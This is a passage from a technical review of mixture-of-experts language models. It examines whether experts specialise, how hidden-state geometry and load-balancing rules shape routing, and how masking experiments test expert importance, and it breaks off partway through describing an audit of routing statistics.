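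This shows that routing depends on context, but not that it depends on the colon's grammatical role, because the text surrounding colons also differs greatly between code, prose and times. Python code that contains both type annotations and times would help to separate the effect of the colon's role from that of the surrounding text.

For a broader test, Ye and colleagues took about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish and grouped tokens whose top experts matched at every layer from 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained brand names such as Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald, and another "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

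Groups of tokens that share a path are bound to be more uniform than the tokens of a single expert. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, a token can take about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens with the same path probably have very similar hidden states. A fair test of whether paths are special would compare these groups with equally small groups formed another way.

Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using only the part of the hidden state visible to the router, only the part it is blind to, or the whole hidden state. They then grouped tokens that stayed in the same clusters across all nine layers. An automated check rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable in all three cases. Ten tokens from a group included, on average, 1.1 different tokens for the blind part, 1.4 for the whole hidden state and 4.3 for the visible part. The blind-part groups were therefore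 mostly repetitions of one word, while the directions that routers respond to seem to bring together different words with a similar meaning or role. This supports the claim about what routers respond to more than the claim that paths are uniquely interpretable. Only forcing tokens onto other paths could show whether the path itself affects the output.

Lasy and colleagues also suggest that paths, or the sets of experts selected together, may be easier to interpret than single experts. If one expert serves injuries, brand names and diodes, a reader who sees it in a log can't tell which of the three was involved, but the experts chosen in other layers can narrow the possibilities.

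## The view that routing mirrors hidden-state geometry and a common core of experts

Tokens that share a path through gpt-oss-20b probably do so because their hidden states are alike. Wang and colleagues explain specialisation in general the same way. They argue that if legal texts and novels go to different experts, it is because earlier layers have already given them different hidden states. On this view, routing merely reflects specialisation already present in the model's representation of text. *The Illusion of Specialization* challenges specialisation on different grounds, arguing that a few experts do much of the processing whatever the subject.

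### Proposition 1

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that the router is a linear map. The scores of two tokens with hidden states x and x′ differ by Wx − Wx′, which equals W(x − x′). Let Π be the projection that keeps only the r directions that account for most of the hidden states in a body of text, and let I − Π keep the rest. Their Proposition 1 is then

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ × ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

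Here ‖WΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. The scores can differ by at most this factor times the distance between the hidden states in those directions, plus a remainder that is usually small. The proof splits x − x′ into its two parts and uses the triangle inequality, by which the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.

In the first section's toy case, the hidden state moved from (1, 2) to (0.9, 2), a distance of 0.1. That router can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1.93, so the scores could change by at most 0.193, and they changed by 0.15. This was enough for expert 2 to replace expert 3 because their scores were almost tied. Proposition 1 limits how far the scores can differ, but it doesn't guarantee that similar tokens get the same experts.

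Near-ties seem to be common in real models. Wang and colleagues kept only the main 1,200 of 2,048 directions in the tenth-layer hidden states of several models. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may be selected experts swapping ranks.

Proposition 1 holds for any matrix, including an untrained router's, so the evidence for the view has to come from measurements. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences in scores were far below the proposition's upper limit. A more useful result comes from the middle layers of five models, where tokens with similar hidden states consistently had similar scores. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones, texts with similar average hidden states also used similar experts. A web text and a mathematical one tended to have less similar hidden states than two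 texts from the same collection, which is a simple explanation for why researchers find experts that are used more for mathematics.

### Why different hidden states can share experts

The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage, but the paper's results support only sufficiency. Two hidden states can be far apart and still produce the same scores if they differ only in directions that the router ignores. In the previous section's example, where the router ignores the third number, the states (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −5) have identical scores, although they point in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.67). Two hidden states also select the same experts if their scores differ by the same amount for every expert.

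Wang and colleagues' own plots show this asymmetry. All pairs of tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some pairs with very different hidden states. Two texts that use the same experts may therefore have quite different hidden states.

Context can also change which experts process a word. When Wang and colleagues put "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text, gpt-oss-20b sent the word to many of the same experts in its first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. *OpenMoE* had reported that routing hardly depended on context, and Wang and colleagues attribute that result to the model's insufficient training.

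### Different solutions to the same problem

Even if hidden states determine routing, a text's content might still predict which experts it will use. Wang and colleagues tested this with solutions written by 60 reasoning models to 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT, a student mathematics competition. They fed the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded the smallest group of experts that accounted for 80% of the assignments. The 60 models only wrote the texts, so each comparison is between two texts passing through the same set of experts.

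Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different problems, and much higher for one model's repeated attempts at the same problem. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as which problem it solved.

The 60% figure means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. If all experts had equal loads, covering 80% of the assignments would take 80% of the experts, and two random groups of that size would overlap by about 67%. If half the experts were enough to cover 80% of the assignments, random groups would overlap by only about 33%.

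The result is also limited evidence against specialisation by subject, because all 30 problems are competition mathematics and a model with mathematics experts could use them for every solution. The experiment does count against a much finer division, in which each kind of problem has its own experts regardless of how the solution is written. Comparing the solutions with legal or medical texts by the same 60 writers would test whether subject matters more than style.

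### Prompts and generated text

Wang and colleagues also gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, three kinds of paired prompts: questions about different concepts in the same style, requests for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and requests for solutions to the same competition problem in different languages. In all three cases, the two prompts used nearly the same experts. During generation, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

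Part of the similarity between prompts may come from shared wording. In a left-to-right language model, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts have the same hidden states and routing up to the first word that differs. If two 30-token prompts differ only in their last three tokens, the routing of the other 27, or 90%, must match. The practical warning still holds, because many studies of specialisation record routing only on short prompts.

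In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b routed a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon to almost the same experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on one handwritten paragraph, raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10% for each of four topics. Removing the same experts raised the error much more when the text included answers as well as prompts. Routing for the exam question and the Wimbledon passage also diverged once the model began to answer the question.

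Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers are preparing the start of the answer. Replies from gpt-oss-20b often begin with a stock phrase such as "We need to", whatever the question, so the hidden states before the reply may be similar too. The effect was weaker when the team removed the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. They found no comparable effect in an ERNIE model that doesn't write out its reasoning. They write in the abstract that near-identical routing is especially common in reasoning models, but their evidence comes mainly from gpt-oss-20b. Other models' routing converged across unrelated texts only when the team repeated each text several times in the prompt.

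### How routers and experts develop together

Even if the router only reflects the hidden states, the experts still have to learn what to do with the tokens they receive. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that training ties the two together. Let rᵢ be expert i's row in the router's matrix, and let wᵢⱼ be the input weights of neuron j inside that expert. When the router sends a token with hidden state x to expert i, the gradients of the prediction loss are

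gradient for rᵢ = γᵢ x

gradient for wᵢⱼ = δᵢⱼ x

Both gradients point along x, though their coefficients γᵢ and δᵢⱼ differ. Unselected experts receive neither gradient. Over many tokens, an expert's router row and its neurons therefore accumulate weighted sums of the same hidden states. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

A router row and a neuron in its expert can end up with different weights even if they learn from the same tokens. Suppose an expert receives two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the router row adds them with coefficients of 1 and 0.1, it changes by (1, 0.1). If a neuron adds them with coefficients of 0.1 and 1, it changes by (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between these changes is only about 0.2. Ahrac and colleagues also acknowledge that AdamW, the usual training algorithm, rescales each gradient and so changes its direction.

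They therefore looked for coupling in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each expert in these models has two input matrices, called the gate and up projections. This gate is separate from the router. Among selected experts, a higher router score went with a stronger response in both projections. The comparison between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. The table gives the average difference in response strength, in standard deviations.

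| Model | Gate projection | Up projection |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | +0.292 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 | −0.014 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | +0.281 |

Ahrac and colleagues found more direct evidence by intervening on OLMoE. They kept the selected experts and their routing weights fixed, but removed the part of each expert's input that lay along its router row. In 15 of 16 layers, this increased prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing one of 32 control directions. The direction that the router uses to select an expert therefore also matters to the expert's computation. It was the most damaging of the 33 directions in only one layer, though, so experts also use other information.

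Finally, they replaced the learned router with a clustering rule. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to its own hidden state, with a bias to balance the load. In a billion-parameter model trained from scratch, perplexity was only 2.6% higher than with a learned router (15.40 against 15.01). The extra errors were mostly on rare words and on tokens near the boundary between experts.

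This supports the idea that routing is largely a way of grouping similar hidden states. It's harder to say how much of the router's value the clustering recovers, because the experiment didn't compare the clustering with a poor router, such as one with fixed random weights. The experts and hidden states also had all of training to adapt to the new rule.

### Whether experts cover separate regions

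Routing could group similar hidden states without giving each expert a clearly separate kind of input. Tian, Xu and Li examined this in 18 layers of six models in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026). For each expert, they found the 128 directions in which its tokens varied most around their average. They then compared how much these directions differed between experts with how much they differed between small neighbourhoods of one expert's tokens and all of that expert's tokens. The first difference was 0.78 to 1.06 times the second, so the experts' directions overlap heavily.

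This measure leaves out the averages. Two groups of tokens that varied in the same directions around very different averages would count as overlapping, even though a clustering router could easily separate them.

Tian and colleagues also found that the selected experts' directions fitted each token better than those of other experts with similar loads, which typically left 28% more of the hidden state unexplained. Some of this advantage is expected, because the directions come from tokens the router had sent to those experts. In a separate test on three models, adding the lower-ranked selected experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Overlapping inputs are therefore poor evidence that experts are redundant.

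### What a geometric cause leaves open

A routing pattern can be meaningful even if hidden-state geometry explains it. If the hidden states of medical texts lie close together and the router sends them to the same experts, those experts receive medical text and can learn from it. Every linear classifier satisfies a version of Proposition 1, including those that researchers use to detect a text's language or topic in a hidden state, and these classifiers still detect something about the text.

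The proposition also takes the router's matrix as given, although training determines which differences between hidden states the matrix amplifies or ignores. Wang and colleagues found that trained routers align with the main directions in ordinary text, route scrambled text less confidently and, under a balancing loss, learn to suppress directions that all tokens share. They also suspect that Mixtral's experts specialise so little because its developers started them as copies of an existing dense network. If that is right, how much experts specialise depends on their starting point as well as on the hidden states.

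Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is an unsolved problem. This may be too pessimistic for the narrower question of why the router chose an expert. The router's choices in Qwen3-30B-A3B depend on at most 128 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions, so explaining them requires understanding only that part. Explaining what the selected experts do with the whole hidden state is harder.

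### The Standing Committee

*The Illusion of Specialization* looks for groups of experts that stay important in every subject. It uses OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark sorted into nine domains. The method, called CommitteeAudit, has four steps for each layer:

1. It averages each expert's routing weight over the questions in a domain.
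2. It keeps only the domains whose routing is distinctive enough, judging by how closely the questions within a domain cluster together.
3. It ranks the experts in each domain and keeps those that are in the top k in more than 80% of the domains. With nine domains, this means at least eight.
4. From these, it removes any expert that another beats on both average rank and consistency of rank. The experts that remain are the layer's "Standing Committee".

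The committees had between one and five members. Four of the 64 routed experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received 70.5% of the routing weight, the largest share for any committee. The lists of top experts in different domains had an average overlap of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, that is equivalent to sharing between seven and eight of the top eight experts.

In the paper's full results, the committee had more than half the routing weight in none of OLMoE's 16 layers, 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 and 5 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass".

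The paper reports that words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" often go to the same committee members in several domains, while chemical symbols, biomedical terms and financial jargon are spread over many other experts. It infers that the committee controls reasoning and syntax, and that peripheral experts supply knowledge of particular subjects. The evidence for syntax is reasonable, but the routing of words like "suppose" is weak evidence that the committee controls reasoning. A term's spread over many experts also doesn't show that those experts store knowledge about it.

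### What the last token of a question can show

The main difficulty is that, by default, the study records routing only at the last token of each question, where exam prompts often share the same wording. The experts that process that wording would rank highly in every domain even if specialists had processed the rest of each question.

The reported shares fit this explanation. If an expert is selected for every question and given an average weight, it receives 1/k of the total weight. The table compares the shares of some committees with the shares they would receive under this assumption.

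| Model and layer | Committee members | Selected per token | Share if always selected at average weight | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 11 | 3 | 6 | 50% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 70.5% |
| OLMoE, 8 | 2 | 8 | 25% | 29.7% |
| OLMoE, 16 | 3 | 8 | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 33 | 5 | 8 | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 46 | 3 | 8 | 37.5% | 50.9% |

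The paper's Gini coefficients support the same conclusion. The coefficient is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a single expert receives everything. If a layer used the same k of its N experts equally for every token, its coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reported averages are slightly higher, at 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947, so routing across all these questions is about as concentrated as routing for a single token.

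To check that the result did not depend on exam questions, the team repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, each committee receiving between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. But the members were mostly different, which suggests that each kind of text has its own core. In the 14 layers they report, the web and exam committees share one member in eight layers and none in the other six. Chance would produce about one shared member across all 14 layers, so there is some continuity between the two.

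The committees also changed when the team altered the number of experts OLMoE selects per token. When the model selected six experts instead of eight, 39% of the original members remained, and fewer than 30% remained when it selected 12 or 16. Some turnover is expected because changing the number of experts also changes the hidden states in later layers.

The team also masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to over 30%. The paper acknowledges that it did not test masking other experts that run equally often. In the worst case, only about 5% of the answers given were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that masking disrupted how the model produces an answer, in addition to any loss of knowledge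 or reasoning.

Wang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the committees. If all the hidden states in a dataset share a common component, perhaps because of similar syntax, that component adds the same amount to an expert's score for every token. With the toy router, a shared component of (0, 2) would add 2, 1.4, 0 and −2 to the scores of experts 1 to 4. The router would then select experts 1 and 2 for most tokens, unless the rest of the hidden state raised the other experts' scores enough to offset the difference.

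### What defenders of specialisation can keep

A common core can coexist with specialisation by subject, as long as the specialists are a minority. Chaudhari and colleagues found only a few strong specialists in DeepSeekMoE, and Hu and colleagues describe most experts as broadly general. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) scored experts on mathematics questions in four models and found the specialists concentrated in certain layers. In gpt-oss-20b, mathematical expressions and key terms scored much higher than the other tokens in a question, so a study that records only the last token would miss most of this pattern.

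Herbst and colleagues think experts perform narrow operations, so they can accept the common core of experts more easily. An expert that processes "the" or the end of a question would be used often in every subject.

*SAE Interprets MoE* found no sign of generalists in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models with reported committees. Each of the 128 experts was the main contributor to some features, and no expert's features overlapped substantially with those of many others. This doesn't rule out a common core, because the analysis counts rare and common features equally. An expert could be the main contributor to only a few features and still contribute to many tokens if those features were very common, such as those for "the" or a comma. In layer 46, the expert with the fewest features has 83 out of about a million.

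Zhou and colleagues argue that specialisation can also coexist with shared experts if it lies in the neurons inside them. They found that during pre-training, the importance of individual neurons for each subject shifted within the experts while measurements of whole experts stayed stable. Experts can therefore change what they do for a subject without a visible change in how often the router selects them.

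## Whether load balancing creates or erases specialisation

Hidden-state geometry can explain which tokens a router groups together, but the balancing rule limits which groupings the router can use. If that rule determines whether code and law go to different experts, a routing audit partly measures the effects of the training recipe. Similar expert loads across subjects would then be weak evidence that experts can't specialise by subject, and balancing might be why an expert has many unrelated features.

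Comparing released models doesn't settle whether load balancing creates or erases specialisation, because their training recipes differ in several ways at once. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) lists six recent open models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a balancing penalty in the training loss, MiMo-V2.6 uses a bias on each expert's score, and DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 use both. The six also differ in the algorithm that trains the router.

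### The small-batch argument

Each training update uses a global batch, often hundreds of sequences or more. The software splits it into micro-batches, the few sequences that one processor handles at a time. *Demons in the Detail* points out that a micro-batch often contains text from a single domain.

Suppose a layer has eight experts and selects one per token, and the training text covers four equally common subjects, one of which is code. The router sends each subject to its own pair of experts and splits the tokens evenly between them. Over the global batch, every expert receives 12.5% of the tokens, so the Switch-type penalty (before its coefficient) is at its minimum of 1. But a micro-batch of pure code uses only two experts. If the router's probabilities match the loads, the penalty there is 8 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 4. To bring it down to 1, the router has to spread code evenly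 over all eight experts. The same applies to the other three subjects, so every expert ends up with an eighth of each subject's tokens.

The penalty doesn't determine which eighth of the tokens each expert receives. Every document contains verbs, articles and punctuation, so a router that sorts tokens by grammatical role can keep the load fairly even within each document. Balancing over micro-batches therefore favours specialisation by syntax. *Demons in the Detail* suggests that this partly explains why studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found routing patterns for tokens but not for topics.

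Lasy and colleagues use the same argument to support their superposed hypothesis, since an expert that receives a piece of every subject has no single domain. However, those pieces could all be verbs, so the argument implies that an expert handles mixed subjects, but not necessarily unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues also note that OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens and that OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss. A large batch relaxes the constraint only if the software computes the penalty over the whole batch.

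### Micro-batches against the global batch

*Demons in the Detail* tested the argument by changing the number of sequences over which the software counts expert loads. Each processor shares only one count per expert, which adds little communication. If there are too few processors to handle the global batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts over several rounds. The table gives average perplexity on held-out text from several domains.

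| Total parameters | Training tokens | Balancing rule | Small scope | Perplexity | Large scope | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B | 120B | Penalty | 4 sequences | 8.167 | 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| 3.4B | 120B | Bias | 4 sequences | 8.521 | 512 sequences | 8.080 |
| 3.4B | 400B | Penalty | 2 sequences | 7.383 | 512 sequences | 7.198 |
| 15B | 400B | Penalty | 16 sequences | 5.778 | 512 sequences | 5.603 |
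| 43B | 120B | Penalty | 8 sequences | 5.862 | 128 sequences, with buffer | 5.779 |

Routing also changed. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 15% on code, mathematics or English literature, whereas with global balancing many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics. Three collections of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were among the most-used for code.

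A larger scope also includes more tokens, which makes the load estimates less noisy. To separate this from the effect of more varied text, the team computed the penalty on random samples from the global batch that were only as large as a micro-batch. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch, so the benefit comes from the mixture of text. Halving the penalty's coefficient at the small scope helped much less, improving perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154.

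The timing of the change also mattered. In the 400-billion-token run, switching from 2 to 512 sequences after a tenth of training recovered only about 54% of the benefit, and switching halfway recovered about a third. A model that switched from 512 to 2 sequences halfway lost about 95% of the benefit. An auditor would therefore need to know how a model was balanced throughout training, not just at the end.

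Keeping some local balancing can speed up training. Global balancing made each training step of the 43-billion-parameter model 5.8% slower, mostly because some processors had more work than others. Adding a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

These are the best comparisons of scope in large models, but they measure specialisation mainly by selection frequency, as the paper acknowledges. They show that text on different subjects was routed to more distinct sets of experts and that predictions improved, but not that the experts selected for mathematics had learned anything the other experts lacked.

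### The MoE Routing Testbed

Falke and colleagues built their testbed around a form of specialisation they knew to be useful, in which each expert handles one language. Their small model has a single mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts and uses four for each token. The training text contains eight languages, so each language could have four experts of its own. A reference router sends the half of the tokens that are easiest to assign to a language to that language's experts, and routes the rest freely. It reached a lower validation loss than any learned router they tested.

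They then compared four ways of balancing the learned routers: the penalty, the bias, balanced assignment and Sinkhorn routing. Balanced assignment runs an auction that gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens. Sinkhorn routing repeatedly rescales the table of scores until the loads are roughly equal. The scope ranged from 1 to 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens, but they tested the bias only at the largest scope.

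When the load-balancing penalty covered a single sequence, weakening it raised routing purity (the average share of an expert's tokens that come from its main language) but made expert use less even. When the penalty covered more text, purity could be high while expert use stayed even. The four methods differed little when the penalty covered the most text.

When experts had limited capacity and dropped the tokens that exceeded it, purity fell, and the best predictions came instead from strong balancing over a small scope. Dropping tokens hurt predictions more than specialisation helped them. Developers who enforce strict capacity limits may therefore have good reason to suppress specialisation.

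Falke and colleagues also trained a model with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training text. Scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences produced almost the same overall balance, but larger scopes gave lower loss, especially on arXiv papers and mathematics. The team attributes this to better specialisation, which is plausible but remains an inference because their purity measure applies only to the mixture of languages.

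Languages with different scripts are about the easiest categories for a router to separate, so medicine and law might not separate as readily under the same settings. The testbed still shows that balancing can block a useful division. Purity also depended on the layer. In models with eight layers, it was low in the first mixture-of-experts layer under every setting and high in the last.

### Proposition 2

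Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of how a balancing penalty changes the router. They write each hidden state as a part μ that all tokens in the batch share and a part ξ that differs between tokens and averages to zero:

x = μ + ξ

They simplify the penalty to the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and equal probabilities:

L = ‖average of softmax(Wx) − (1/N, …, 1/N)‖²

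When the scores s are small, the softmax is close to a straight line, and expert i's probability is about 1/N + (sᵢ − s̄)/N, where s̄ is the average score over the experts. Averaging over tokens removes ξ, which leaves

L ≈ (1/N²) Σ (rᵢ·μ − m)², summing over the N experts

where rᵢ is expert i's row of W and m is the average of rᵢ·μ over the experts. This is Proposition 2: a router that minimises the penalty must give every expert nearly the same score from μ. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the selection, so the router in effect ignores μ.

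In the previous section's toy router, a shared component of (0, 2) added 2, 1.4, 0 and −2 to the four scores. If training changed the second number in every row of W to 0.5, the shared component would add 1 to each score, and only the first number of the hidden state would affect which experts the router selects.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the proposition might explain why micro-batch balancing does harm, because what tokens share varies from one small batch to the next. Suppose code tokens have an average hidden state of (3, 1, 0) and legal tokens (3, −1, 0), while the third number depends on a word's grammatical role. In a batch with equal amounts of both, μ is (3, 0, 0), so the router can still use the second number to separate code from law. If each batch contains only one subject, the router has to ignore both averages, and therefore their difference, (0, 2, 0). That leaves only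 the third number, so the router can separate tokens by grammar but not by subject.

The derivation assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance, so Wang and colleagues expect a partial effect in real models. The proposition also doesn't cover balancing with a bias, because that method produces no gradient for W.

### Whether trained models fit the proposition

Wang and colleagues compare gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a balancing penalty, with Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not become correspondingly more alike. The router responds less to the shared direction, as the proposition predicts. They do not find this weaker response in Trinity-Mini.

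The two models were also trained with different optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Wang and colleagues list AdamW for gpt-oss-20b and, for Trinity-Mini, Muon, a newer method that makes a weight update about equally strong in all its directions. Trinity-Mini's hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so its router may have had less to suppress. A second pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, shows a similar contrast but has the same problem, so neither pair isolates the effect of balancing.

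Hernanz varied the two factors separately in small models with 55 million active parameters. Under the same bias rule, training most of the network with Muon instead of AdamW raised the average cosine similarity between inputs to the first router from 0.07 to about 0.4, so the optimiser alone can change how similar the hidden states are. Adding a weak balancing penalty reduced the difference between the experts' average scores with both optimisers and every random seed, as Proposition 2 predicts. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of released models, but Hernanz didn't report whether the penalty changed specialisation.

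In a further test, Hernanz subtracted the batch average from the first router's inputs for the first 3,000 steps. Early in training, the busiest expert's load fell from 3.3–4.7 times its fair share to about 1.1 times, and the loss hardly changed. Ignoring what all text has in common therefore seems to do little harm, at least early on. The results in *Demons in the Detail* suggest that it is more harmful to ignore the differences between subjects.

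Ahrac and colleagues found that the penalty also makes the experts' rows of the router's matrix more alike. Unlike the prediction loss, the penalty sends gradients to every row. In their comparison, rows trained with a penalty were nearly three times as similar to each other as rows trained with a bias alone.

Experts with similar rows can still receive different tokens. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both raises it to 0.8, but the difference between the two scores stays the same for every token. The version with the penalty also included a z-loss, which discourages large scores. The z-loss pushes all of a token's scores in the same direction, whereas the balancing penalty raises some and lowers others, so the z-loss may explain part of the similarity.

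### Equal quality from different routing designs

Although routing patterns depend heavily on the recipe, the differences between them may not show up in the loss. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained five routing designs in models with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. One design selects 12 experts at once, while another selects four experts three times in a row, updating the token after each round. Over three runs each, perplexity ranged only from 33.93 to 34.72, and the designs passed a statistical test for equivalence within about one point.

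All five designs score experts by cosine similarity and use the same balancing penalty, so the result doesn't test balancing. A standard linear router with more parameters did better, with a perplexity of 32.76. A router with fixed random directions reached 35.03 in a single run, so learned routing does little to improve perplexity in models this small.

Experts can have distinct functions even when perplexity is equal. In the companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, blocking one expert associated with place names reduced the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts. Falke and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor guide to specialisation. In their small models, a combined score for purity and even use had a rank correlation of −0.80 with loss on the language mixture, but only −0.28 on ordinary training text. A study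 of balancing therefore has to measure specialisation directly.

### Training experts to separate subjects

Developers can also train for separation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, keep the balancing penalty and add a second one that is lower when different subjects use different experts. For each pair of subjects j and k, they average the router's probabilities over the subject's text to get p̄ⱼ and p̄ₖ, then compute

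pair penalty = −log(JS(p̄ⱼ, p̄ₖ) + ε)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The logarithm makes the penalty strongest for subjects with nearly identical routing.

They justify this by splitting the mutual information between tokens and experts into a part between subjects and a part within them. Suppose the load entropy is 2 bits, the average entropy of a subject's loads is 1.5 bits, and the mean per-token entropy is 0.5 bits. The mutual information is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits, of which 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits is between subjects and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit is within them. Ordinary balancing over a large batch favours neither part, while the new penalty increases the part between subjects.

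Li and colleagues trained models with 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematics. They labelled the text with either these three categories or 49 finer ones. In the largest model, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 35.59 to 36.34 with three labels and to 36.65 with 49. The smallest model's average fell slightly with three labels and rose by 0.8 points with 49. Most scores are low and the gains are small, so differences between training runs could account for some of the gains.

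The team also shuffled the rows of one layer's router, which sends tokens to the wrong experts. Perplexity usually rose more in the models trained for separation than in the ordinary model, most of all in layer 4 of the version with 49 labels. Their experts had therefore become harder to interchange. But shuffling disrupts every kind of specialisation, so it can't show that the difference lies in subject knowledge.

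Still, experts can evidently separate by subject in a model that is trained with a balancing penalty and predicts well. When an ordinary model lacks this separation, it may be because nothing in its training encouraged it.

### Mixtral and the dense-copy explanation

*Demons in the Detail* attributes Mixtral's weak specialisation by subject to micro-batch balancing. Wang and colleagues instead suspect that the cause is sparse upcycling, the method of starting a model from copies of a dense network.

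Copying could plausibly delay specialisation. If all experts are identical and the selected experts' weights add up to one, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ E(x) = E(x)

whichever experts the router selects. At the first step, the prediction loss therefore gives the router no gradient, and a balancing penalty can shape its choices without competition. The experts begin to differ only as they receive different tokens or different weights. Since early routing choices tend to persist, a poor start might leave a lasting mark.

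Neither paper tests its explanation on Mixtral or directly confirms the copying account. *Demons in the Detail* does show that a small balancing scope can weaken specialisation by subject when nothing else differs between the models. Copying is therefore not needed to explain Mixtral's pattern, though copying and Mixtral's small number of experts may each have contributed.

### An experiment that could decide

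A decisive test would compare models that differ only in the balancing rule and its scope. Both a penalty and a bias would be tested with micro-batch counts and with global counts. Models within each comparison would share the same data, starting weights and optimiser, and repeating the comparison with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The strength of each rule would need adjusting so that overall expert use was equally even. A second set of models, started from copies of a dense model, would also test the explanation for Mixtral.

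Falke and colleagues' small models needed only about 10.5 billion training tokens each, so a first version would require modest compute. Measuring what the experts do would be harder. Researchers could, for example, measure how strongly each expert prefers code, then mask the experts with the strongest preference. As a control, they would mask other experts that run equally often on code but show no preference for it. In both cases, they would measure how much worse the model predicts code and other text.

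Suppose global balancing produced more experts that the router strongly favours for code. If masking them hurt performance on code much more than masking control experts did, and hurt performance on other text little, the balancing rule would have changed what the experts learned. If masking either group did the same damage, the rule would have changed where tokens go without giving the experts distinct abilities.

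## Whether routing statistics predict what happens when an expert is removed or forced

Researchers need masking experiments because an expert can be used often without being important to the model's predictions. Suppose one expert runs on 30% of tokens, but the experts selected alongside it supply nearly the same information. Removing it would hardly change the predictions. Another expert might run on only 1% of tokens but be the only source of information needed to process those tokens, and a usage count would still rank it far below the first.

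Engineers who prune a model by deleting its least-used experts assume that less-used experts matter less. Until recently, few researchers had tested this assumption on individual tokens.

### An audit of four statistics

Engmann and colleagues tested it on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using Wikipedia text. They calculated four statistics for each expert: how often it runs, its average routing weight when selected, the average size of its output, and how much its output varies. For each statistic, they examined five layers of each model as follows:

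1. They sampled 200 token positions.
2. At each position, they ranked the experts the router had selected by the statistic.
3. They set the highest-ranked expert's output to zero at that position and recorded the change in the loss for the next token.
4. They did the same for the lowest-ranked expert and subtracted the second change from the first.

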